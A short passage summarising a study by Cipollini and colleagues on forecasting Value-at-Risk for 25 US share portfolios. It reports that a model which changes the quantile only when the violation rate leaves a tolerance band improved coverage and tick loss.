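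Some forecasts improve both coverage and accuracy. Cipollini and colleagues forecast the VaR of 25 US share portfolios from daily returns between 2010 and 2020. They divided each return by its forecast volatility and modelled the quantile of the result. Most models that let this quantile change over time did not consistently beat a constant quantile. The exception was a model that keeps the quantile fixed until the observed violation rate leaves an interval around the stated rate. It improved coverage, the independence of violations and tick loss, which suggests that a forecaster can use a coverage test to decide when to change a model.
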